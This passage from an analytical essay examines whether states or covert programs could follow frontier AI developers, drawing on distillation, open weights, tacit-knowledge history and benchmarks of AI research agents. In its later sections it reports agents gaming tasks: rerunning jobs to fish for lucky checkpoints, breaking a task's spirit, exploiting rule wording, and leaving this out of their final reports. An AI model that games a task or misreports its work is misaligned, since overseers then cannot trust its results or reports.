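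Some followers may have distilled from leaders without permission. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and we can't tell from the accusation alone how much their models gained. But the amounts could have been large enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1. If the accusation is right, part of these companies' speed came from Anthropic's work, and their staff numbers understate what it would take to follow without such outputs.

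### When leaders publish less

A leader that stops publishing papers and code can still sell its model. Followers then lose the descriptions that narrow their search, so they need more researchers and compute to test methods. They still know that the result is possible, and they can usually still get the model's outputs. To cut off the outputs too, the leader would have to keep its strongest models for itself or for selected customers, and give up revenue from everyone else.

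A company can also keep a method secret only until another company publishes something similar. After DeepSeek published R1, later followers could manage without OpenAI's account of o1. OpenAI's silence therefore hindered the earliest followers much more than those who waited. A covert program without an urgent deadline could let others work out the method and publish it first.

Companies' decisions about openness are hard to predict. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to come "eventually". Alibaba had also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu, another Chinese company, moved towards openness by releasing ERNIE 4.5 as an open model, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Epoch AI thinks the future gap between open and closed models depends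 heavily on such decisions, which government strategy, business incentives and chief executives' beliefs all influence. An agreement that required or forbade openness would also change how much help followers get.

Even if researchers publish less from now on, followers can still use what is already public. Prime Intellect's offline agents could draw on years of published research, and so can any engineer with a copy of the literature. A follower would mainly miss the newest methods, which matter most for reaching the current frontier and least for exceeding a capability ceiling set well below it.

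### Downloading the weights

An open-weight model saves a follower more staff than any other kind of help, because its developer has already finished the training. The follower still needs chips and engineers to install the model and keep it running. A handful of people can probably do this on a small scale, though serving millions of users would take many more.

The saving in compute is just as large. Generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. Someone who downloaded the model could generate about 45 trillion tokens with the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train it. If a capability ceiling were set below what a downloadable model can do, a state could breach it without training anything, and inspectors would have no research team to find.

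Weights are much less useful to a state that wants to go further. They are a list of numbers and contain no record of why the developer chose one method over another or which experiments failed. Developers often release them without the training data or the full training software. The new owner can still adapt the model by training it further on its own examples, which takes far less work than starting from scratch. DeepSeek improved Alibaba's Qwen models in this way, but it had just built R1 and knew how to train a reasoning model. A team that had only run other people's models would lack that experience.

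If Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other open developers stopped releasing their models tomorrow, a state that relied on downloads would keep everything it had, but it would fall further behind the frontier for as long as others made progress. To start catching up, it would first have to find or train people who could prepare data, design experiments and rescue a failing training run.

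## What a follower must still learn by practice and experiment

Engineers learn much of this work by doing it or by working beside someone who has done it before. The skill they gain this way, which written accounts leave out, is called tacit knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". If training a large model depends heavily on such knowledge, a follower needs experienced staff, or time for its own staff to gain experience, however much it can read or download.

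### Copying a laser and a bomb

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study, followed the spread of the TEA laser, a small laboratory gas laser that works at normal atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and announced it two years later. The laser was cheap, and anyone who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists there, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique originated.

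Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already large. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that an article gives enough detail to show that its authors succeeded, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the 12 links that Collins recorded, somebody moved to another laboratory for a long period. Only people who had built a working laser could pass on the skill. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built one, and both failed.

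Some scientists kept useful details to themselves because they were competing, but often the experts didn't know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Somebody working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Laboratories could also waste effort on unnecessary precision. One couldn't machine its electrodes to the exact curve it thought it needed, but electrodes filed roughly to shape worked in another laboratory, and lengths of aluminium banister rail worked in a third.

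Collins thought his case probably showed tacit knowledge unusually well, because the field was new and the work experimental. The case also allows that followers with enough expertise could work things out for themselves. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, and seem to have been working towards it independently.

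The atomic bomb is a better guide to projects that need thousands of people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb-making depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability if designers stopped training successors. Much of their evidence comes from countries that built a bomb after the United States.

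The Soviet Union had the best written help. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave its spies a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, and a Soviet physicist who later joined the atomic espionage department found about 10,000 pages of reports there, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, decided to copy the bomb. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the study, that this took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Khariton asked for 70 people for his design laboratory, somebody asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later recalled that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Engineering caused the most trouble, especially casting large blocks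 of uniform explosive and setting them off at the same instant.

The Federation of American Scientists gives the spies more credit, citing estimates that they saved the Soviet Union about two years. Both accounts could be right. MacKenzie notes that the Soviet team pursued fewer approaches in parallel because it knew which ones had worked. That can shorten a project even if the chosen approach takes as many people as before. The four years also included building a plutonium industry in a country that the war had devastated, so they are weak evidence of how long the design alone would have taken.

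Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and who helped write a manual from memory. In November 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for their whole atomic research establishment, including work on reactors. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working only on weapons. Britain set out to copy the American bomb, but the work took five years and produced a different design. None of the Los Alamos veterans knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. The team also used PVC tape to fill gaps between the explosive blocks.

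Los Alamos also underestimated how many people it would need. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, whereas the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment only had to produce a design on paper.

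As far as MacKenzie could tell, every country that followed the United States succeeded with its first nuclear test. The best-known failures were at an American laboratory, Livermore, which opened in 1952. It had access to everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two bombs failed. Dennis attributes this partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, though Livermore was also trying a new kind of bomb core rather than just copying an earlier design. Dennis concludes that a lack of skill makes a weapons program fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably doesn't stop it.

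Experience also seems to matter more for advanced weapons than for basic ones. Dennis writes that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. They worked on compact, highly efficient bombs, in which a small change can cause failure. Larger, simpler bombs tolerate more error. If AI is similar, rare expertise would matter most at the frontier, and less to a state breaking a capability ceiling set well below it.

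AI developers can copy a program exactly, whereas bomb designers never get two castings of explosive quite alike. AI developers can also run many small experiments a day, so they should learn from mistakes faster than bomb designers. But keeping thousands of chips running together is partly a physical engineering job, and buying the equipment doesn't provide the skill to use it. By 1991 Iraq had bought furnaces, precision instruments and computer programs for its nuclear program, but it still lacked skilled staff and a finished bomb design.

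### Rebuilding results from machine-learning papers

There is also evidence that machine learning papers leave things out. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes his attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote all the code himself and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his version confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

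He also contacted the authors of 50 papers with questions. Their answers made a striking difference.

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| All other papers | 205 | 139 | 68% |

Raff presumably wrote to authors mostly when he was stuck, so the 50 papers were probably harder than average. Replies seem to have supplied what the text lacked, much as telephone calls did for the laser builders. But the difference may exaggerate how much a reply helps, because authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, and Raff suggests that hearing from them could have made him try harder.

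Authors could have written down much of the missing information, so it wasn't tacit in the strict sense. Raff remembers them leaving out a step or a hyperparameter (a setting researchers choose before training), or using unclear notation. Working code would usually contain this information, so his success rate applies to a follower that has only the paper.

Raff never reproduced a paper that required a computing cluster, even though he had access to one. This is his most relevant result for large language models, which developers train on clusters of thousands of chips. He wasn't sure why. The software for clusters may have been immature, or the authors may have said too little about how they had organised theirs. He did better than expected on papers that needed a graphics processor, and suspected that free software such as PyTorch had made those chips easy to use. Developers have since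 published tools for training across large clusters too, so a newcomer today would probably find this easier than Raff did.

Raff attempted all of the study's reproductions himself. He chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing, and he wasn't an expert in every topic. He failed to reproduce any of the papers he tried on Bayesian methods or fairness, where a specialist might have succeeded. Counting successes also leaves out the effort involved, and one paper took him four and a half years of intermittent work. Raff suggested measuring how long a paper takes to reproduce, as medical researchers measure how long patients survive, and *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) uses that approach.

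His attempts ended in 2017, before large language models and coding agents, so the 63.5 per cent figure describes an earlier period. More recent figures are hard to compare with it because researchers use "reproducible" to mean several different things, which *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) tries to sort out. In the newest tests, AI agents try to reproduce the work. Their results range from complete failure on PRBench's physics papers to recovering most of a known improvement in Prime Intellect's offline speedrun.

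### What imitation costs companies in other industries

Economists have directly measured the cost of following, though not in AI. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and compared the innovator's cost of developing a product and bringing it to market with an imitator's. These costs included research, prototypes, factory equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as innovation and took about 70 per cent as long.

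An imitator with the average cost and time, 65 per cent of the innovator's money and 70 per cent of its time, would spend at 0.65 / 0.70, or 93 per cent, of the innovator's rate. If spending on staff followed the same pattern, a typical imitator would have had almost as many people at work as the innovator, but for a shorter time. This inference is rough, because the costs include equipment and the cases varied widely. In about half of them, the imitator's cost was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent of the innovator's.

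In about one case in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating. Mansfield and his colleagues attributed this mainly to the innovator's technical lead. The innovator often had know-how, gained from related products, that patents didn't disclose and rivals couldn't easily get.

These percentages don't carry over directly to AI. Copying a new chemical may require building a factory, whereas a follower that downloads publicly available model weights may spend almost nothing on development. The study also covers only products that reached the market, leaving out innovators' failed projects, so it understates the advantage of imitation. The final training run is more comparable to the costs in the study, because a follower that trains its own model has to pay for one, as the leader did.

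Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal offered an explanation for why some companies imitate more easily than others. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989) they argued that research has two results. It produces new knowledge, and it builds absorptive capacity, which is the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries. In their model, company i adds to its technical knowledge by the amount

z = M + γ × (θ × R + T)

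Here M is the company's own research, R is its rivals' research, and θ is the share of R that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The company can use only a fraction γ of the leaked research and T, and γ rises with M. If γ is zero, the company gains nothing from the public literature, even if it is complete.

Suppose the available outside knowledge is worth 100 units. A company whose own research is worth 10 units can use 60 per cent of that knowledge, so it gains 70 units in total. A company whose own research is worth 1 unit can use only 5 per cent, so it gains 6. The first company does ten times as much research as the second and gains almost twelve times as much knowledge.

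Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on American manufacturers, using research spending as a share of sales and a survey of research managers. Companies tended to respond more strongly to the relevance of basic science, which is harder to turn into products, than to the relevance of applied science. This finding fits the idea that companies do research partly to learn, but it doesn't measure how much they learned.

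Epoch AI relays unconfirmed word of mouth that Anthropic, which already had an experienced team, reproduced OpenAI's advance in reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. If true, this is a good example of absorptive capacity, since a state that set up a new laboratory on the day of the announcement could have done very little with the same information.

### What MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend on experiments

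The financial accounts of two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, provide more direct evidence. A follower that could simply copy what worked would need little experiment compute, the computing power used for trials, tests and failed runs. Both companies disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with estimates of the cost of the companies' final training runs.

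They estimated the cost of each run as

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. A run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would take about 3.7 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 25 per cent utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $7.4 million. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, and repeated the calculation many times with different utilisation rates and prices. The last column below is the remainder after final runs.

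| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should spend a larger share on final runs than a leader, because it can skip tests that others have already run. MiniMax fits this prediction, but its share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, a figure that is somewhat too low because the total still includes research on video. Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's. Because the evidence covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, Denain and Wu call it inconclusive. Two weeks later, another Epoch AI essay concluded more firmly from the same figures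 that learning from leaders isn't enough to remove followers' experiment costs.

Followers will probably repeat much of the search, because papers leave out settings, as Raff found, and leaders rarely publish their failures. The best settings can also depend on the model's size, the training data and the type of chip, so a follower may have to test them again.

But MiniMax and Zhipu AI aren't pure followers. They compete with each other and with DeepSeek and Moonshot, and they do original research, such as CISPO, a form of reinforcement learning that MiniMax devised in 2025. "Everything else" also includes generating training data and training models the companies never released, some of which isn't search. The accounts don't separate these activities, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the $109 million or $189 million went on rediscovering what OpenAI already knew.

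Comparing shares of spending can also obscure a large saving. If following cut the cost of both the experiments and the final run to a tenth of the leader's, the final run's share would not change. In absolute terms, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Zhipu AI and 41 times as much as MiniMax on everything except final runs. Those ratios overstate what following saved, because OpenAI built stronger models and investigated many more questions, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a follower has to repeat the leader's whole search.

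A covert program that wanted only to copy a known capability could skip the original research and spend less than either Chinese company. Anthropic says MiniMax obtained outputs from a stronger model on a large scale, and a program that couldn't do so might have to spend more on other experiments. Either way, it would need people who could choose experiments and interpret the results, though the accounts don't show how many.

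### Hiring people who already know how

A follower can avoid some of this learning by hiring people who have already done it. Dennis describes how the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, spread from Berkeley in the 1930s. The Berkeley group published many papers, but other laboratories often couldn't build a cyclotron without one of the group's former students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. More recently, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about fast detonators.

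AI researchers change jobs often, and a few of them can take a great deal of experience with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company, starting from nothing, built its system for training large models in less than a year. According to Epoch AI, methods also spread through moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI and through gossip between researchers. It doubts that these channels favour followers, because leaders also hire from smaller companies and usually pay more. Competition from leaders matters much less to a state that wants to reach a level someone has already shown than to a follower in a race, which must learn faster than the leader. The state's new recruits are just as useful to it if the leader is hiring too.

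Open tools have also reduced how much experience a beginner needs. EleutherAI, a group of largely amateur researchers with little money, trained a model with 20 billion parameters. This suggests that training a fairly large model is easier to learn from public sources than building a TEA laser was in 1971. It doesn't show that amateurs could have matched the leaders, because the largest models at the time were many times bigger.

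Over time, tacit knowledge is often built into ordinary equipment. When biologists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Published training software has done something similar for AI, but mostly for older methods. Staff at the frontier are still working out what the next version should do.

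Informal contact is the hardest of these channels for a covert program to use. Its engineers can't call the researchers who wrote a paper to describe what went wrong, or discuss a failing run with friends at another company, so they would have to arrive with the experience they need. A state with an open AI industry could move experienced staff from its own companies, while other states would have to recruit abroad or let their engineers learn from their own failures.

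A follower could also try to steal the know-how. In the past, a thief could take a blueprint but not the experience of the engineers who made it work. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, warns that this is changing as organisations write down their working knowledge for AI agents to use, in files that an intruder can copy. How much a follower gains from these files depends on whether its own people or agents can put the instructions into practice.

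## How far compute and AI agents can replace skilled staff

A follower can sometimes make up for a lack of experienced engineers with computing power. An inexperienced team wastes computing time on failed runs and slow software, but with enough chips it may still succeed. It can also hand some of the work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, read the results and choose the next step.

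### Skill and computing power as substitutes

A simple model from 2022 shows how much skill a team needs on a given budget. Suppose the team spends B dollars on computing, and chips rented on demand cost p dollars for every 10¹⁵ operations they could do at peak speed. The size of the final training run, in units of 10¹⁵ operations, is then

Q = (B / p) × U / (K × D)

U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run, so if K is 3, experiments and failed runs use two-thirds of the total. D is the price the team pays as a fraction of the on-demand price.

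The last part of the formula, U / (K × D), is the team's talent factor. Good engineers raise U by keeping the chips busy, and lower K by needing fewer trials. D has less to do with skill, but it is included because the most talented teams tend to work for companies that own their data centres. In the model, ownership is assumed to cut the price to 30 per cent of on-demand rental.

The worked example is GPT-3, whose final training run took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2022 an Nvidia A100 chip cost about $2.90 an hour on demand, or $0.0026 for every 10¹⁵ operations at peak speed. A team that ran its chips at that speed, paid full price and needed no experiments would have spent $0.82 million. A team with a budget of $1 million needed a talent factor of 0.82, and one with $10 million needed 0.08.

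| Budget | Talent factor needed | U | K | D | Talent factor reached | Who could probably reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | Only a top laboratory |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 | A start-up with four engineers who had each trained large models for a year |
| $10 million | 0.08 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.10 | Four people with two years of such experience between them |

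The last column is guesswork, based mainly on Google's PaLM for the first row and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model for the last. But the formula is true by definition, so a team with a tenth of the budget needs a talent factor ten times as high. A covert program short of chips therefore needs more experts, and inspectors are more likely to know who they are.

The table probably exaggerates how much skill matters to a state that already has its chips, because D then drops out. The remaining term, U / K, is 0.25 for the top laboratory and 0.06 for the least experienced team, a fourfold difference compared with almost ninefold when D is included. If each team had 2,000 H100s and wanted a final run as large as DeepSeek-V3's, the top laboratory would need about 77 days of computing, including experiments, and the least experienced team about 322. A state willing to wait a year could therefore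 do without much of the rare skill, provided that its team succeeded at all. The model does not account for the risk of failure or for the many extra hours that less experienced people would have to work.

EleutherAI's figures also suggest that such skill is easier to acquire than the table implies. The group reached a utilisation of about 0.38 and spent only a third of its computing on preliminary work, so its U / K was 0.25, the same as the top laboratory's in the example. But it had first practised on smaller models for about a year, and one of its leading members thought it had probably been a bit lucky. Its final run was also less than a third the size of GPT-3's.

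Training methods have improved and chips have become cheaper since 2022. In March 2022, DeepMind published a better rule for dividing computing between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. By that rule, a developer could match GPT-3 with about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI agents as researchers, priced an H100 at $2.50 an hour, or about $0.0007 for every 10¹⁵ operations. With both changes, a developer with $1 million would now need a talent factor of about 0.07, slightly less than one with $10 million needed in 2022.

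The least experienced team in the table could therefore reproduce GPT-3 today for about a tenth of the money, but GPT-3 is now far behind the frontier. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, a team with $10 million would need a factor of 0.23, close to the start-up's. The skill needed to reach a fixed capability falls every year. If states agree on a capability ceiling that only a top laboratory could secretly break at the time, a much weaker team might be able to break it a few years later.

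### Inventing methods on a few chips

The model covers training, but a follower may also have to rediscover methods that leaders keep secret. That seems to take little computing power. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. For each innovation, he read the original paper and estimated the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips. Researchers developed about half of the innovations on hardware no faster than eight H100s. About half also needed no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2.

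The most famous innovation in the catalogue is the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Its inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, and all the experiments in their 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which splits the memory needed for training across chips, used hardware with about the combined speed of 50 H100s, though only for short tests.

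The finding qualifies the argument that a shortage of chips calls for more expertise. A program with few chips can't do a large final training run, but it can do a good deal of research. It would still need good researchers, and probably many of them. The innovations came from many separate groups over about ten years, and Barnett counted the chips those groups used but not their staff. A covert program wouldn't have to invent these methods itself, because their inventors published them. His result matters more for the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, which he couldn't include.

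His figures also leave out two potentially large uses of compute. They cover only the experiments that researchers reported, which excludes failed and exploratory runs, and they omit most later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. Hardware requirements are rising too. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s.

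Checking whether an idea works at scale is probably the hardest part to do without chips. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that practitioners find many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. It also cites Gundlach et al. (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Ideas that work at large scale can also fail in small experiments. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a team limited to small models could have discarded one of the field's most useful methods.

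A small hidden laboratory could therefore produce plausible methods, but it would often have to guess which ones to use in its final run. A follower can guess more safely than a leader if the leader has published the method or accidentally revealed that it uses it. Otherwise the laboratory needs either a larger cluster or researchers who have seen enough methods fail at scale to guess well.

### Agents that reproduce and improve models

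Prime Intellect's speedruns tested agents only on training a small model in fewer steps. Several other tests cover more of the work that staff at an AI company do.

PaperBench gives agents 20 machine-learning papers to reproduce. Another language model grades each attempt against a detailed marking scheme that the original paper's authors have approved. The task resembles that of a follower who has a full paper to work from.

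The task in AISA Group's *PostTrainBench* is closer to building a product. An agent receives a small pretrained model to post-train, and the benchmark compares the result with the finished version that the model's own developers released. The scores below are averages over four small open models from Alibaba, Hugging Face and Google. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent on this first version of the leaderboard.

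| Test | Developers' versions | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 85.0 | 75.9 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 36.2 | 25.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.0 | 41.0 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 43.3 | 18.8 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 71.5 | 24.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 29.2 | 5.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena Hard) | 70.2 | 7.8 |
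| Weighted average | 51.1 | 23.2 |

The agent came close to the developers only on using tools. It did worst on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer to train towards. The developers presumably had much more time and computing power, so the gap isn't purely one of skill. The agents are also several models behind. Stronger ones would surely do better, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

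### Agents that choose the experiments

*TasteVal* tests research taste, a skill that was supposed to be hard to automate. It is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the last two parts on eight new tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, the model under test decides what to try, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, codes and runs every experiment on a single H100. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

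For comparison they recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. The experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret them. At least two attempted each task, and the better or best attempt became the standard. The score is a compute multiplier:

m = (chip time the expert needed) / (chip time the model needed)

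for reaching the same result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result and the model matched it in 20, m would be 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the experiment compute of the best expert. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because scores varied so much between tasks. GPT-4, the oldest model in the test, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

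The difference in cost is even larger. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the H100. A run with a human expert cost $9,123, nearly all of it salary at $119 an hour, which implies about 75 hours of work. A follower short of researchers could buy about thirty agent runs for the price of one expert run.

A single Opus 4.8 agent that both designed the experiments and wrote the code scored about as well as two agents that split the work, at roughly half the cost in model usage fees. On tasks of this kind, one agent can do the work of both a researcher and an engineer for several days.

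However, the tasks were easier than most real research because each had a quick, reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks harder by hiding the score and how it was calculated, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The human experts never attempted the harder versions, so the true comparison with people may be more favorable to the model.

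Agents were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Using a setting that only seemed to help could be an expensive mistake in a final run that costs millions of dollars.

The agents were also not very inventive, but neither were the human experts. An AI classifier sorted 540 of the agents' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. None of the human experts' submissions had a new component either, and 72 per cent of them combined known methods. Probably either the tasks didn't call for invention or 40 hours of chip time wasn't enough for it.

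Some evidence suggests that newer models do more than tune settings. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their improvement from shortening the training schedule. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable went further and added innovations to the leading entry. As the title suggests, it also tended to exploit the wording of the rules.

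### When the agent has to find the method itself

Agents get much weaker results on longer and less structured projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to match the gains of a research paper they have never seen. The first paper was about self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

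Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the paper's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for speed and removed the gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task, 15 per cent was left. Both agents had rerun almost identical training jobs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither agent's final report explained this properly. A project that relied on such agents would need people who could read their work closely and catch the problem.

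A second part of the test is more relevant to following. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had built the task, and their training data probably included the paper. Both showed signs of knowing its details, which put them in the position of a follower with a published method, but neither matched the original result. Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short too, even when Epoch AI gave it the full text of the paper.

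These are early results from only one paper, but they look a lot like what happened to the laser builders and to Raff. The agents knew the method and had software and chips, but couldn't get it to work as well as its inventors had. An experienced engineer might have suspected that a bug or a bad setting caused the disappointing experiments, and kept trying.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues gave an AI agent the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to research each question and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of an article from the publisher of *Nature*.

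The agent was good at engineering, running hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck and catching some of its own fabrications. But it showed poor judgement when it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing unused. Some other researchers thought stricter controls around the model would fix part of this, and Kapoor's team is still improving its system.

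Language models seem to be weaker at choosing methods than at choosing topics. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions of research about as well as human researchers, but did far worse on the concrete approaches. A leader needs to anticipate both. A follower already knows which direction works, but if the leader has kept its method secret, the follower still needs the kind of concrete idea that the models lacked.

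### Agents still need chips for experiments

Even perfect agents wouldn't remove the need for experiments. Forethought asked five current and former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The companies would have 900 times as much labour, but their supply of chips for experiments would grow at its usual rate. The researchers thought progress might speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle. They were very unsure of these estimates, which they gave in March 2024, when agents could do little of this work.

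AI agents would help most with small experiments, because programming time usually limits how many of these a team can run, while large experiments are limited by chips. Agents would therefore help a covert program with few chips to search for methods at the scale Barnett studied, but would be much less help in finding out which of those methods work in a large model.

Running the agents also takes chips, but perhaps not many. Suppose a program ran DeepSeek-V3 as its agent on 16 H100s, at a tenth of their peak speed. The chips would produce about 21,000 tokens a second, enough for some 400 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. If every agent also needed an H100 for its experiments, as in *TasteVal*, the program would need 400 more chips. Newer models are often larger, and agents use compute to read as well as write, so the share of chips used to run them would be higher. Even so, a program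 would probably run out of chips for experiments long before it ran out of agents.

Extra reasoning can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It wrote down predictions in advance, set conditions for stopping a run early, and read more of the literature. They estimated that it needed about 28 per cent less experiment compute, at a 53 per cent higher total cost, although the difference was within the margin of error. That could be a good trade for a program that can't get more chips without being noticed.

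### Leaders, commercial followers and covert programs

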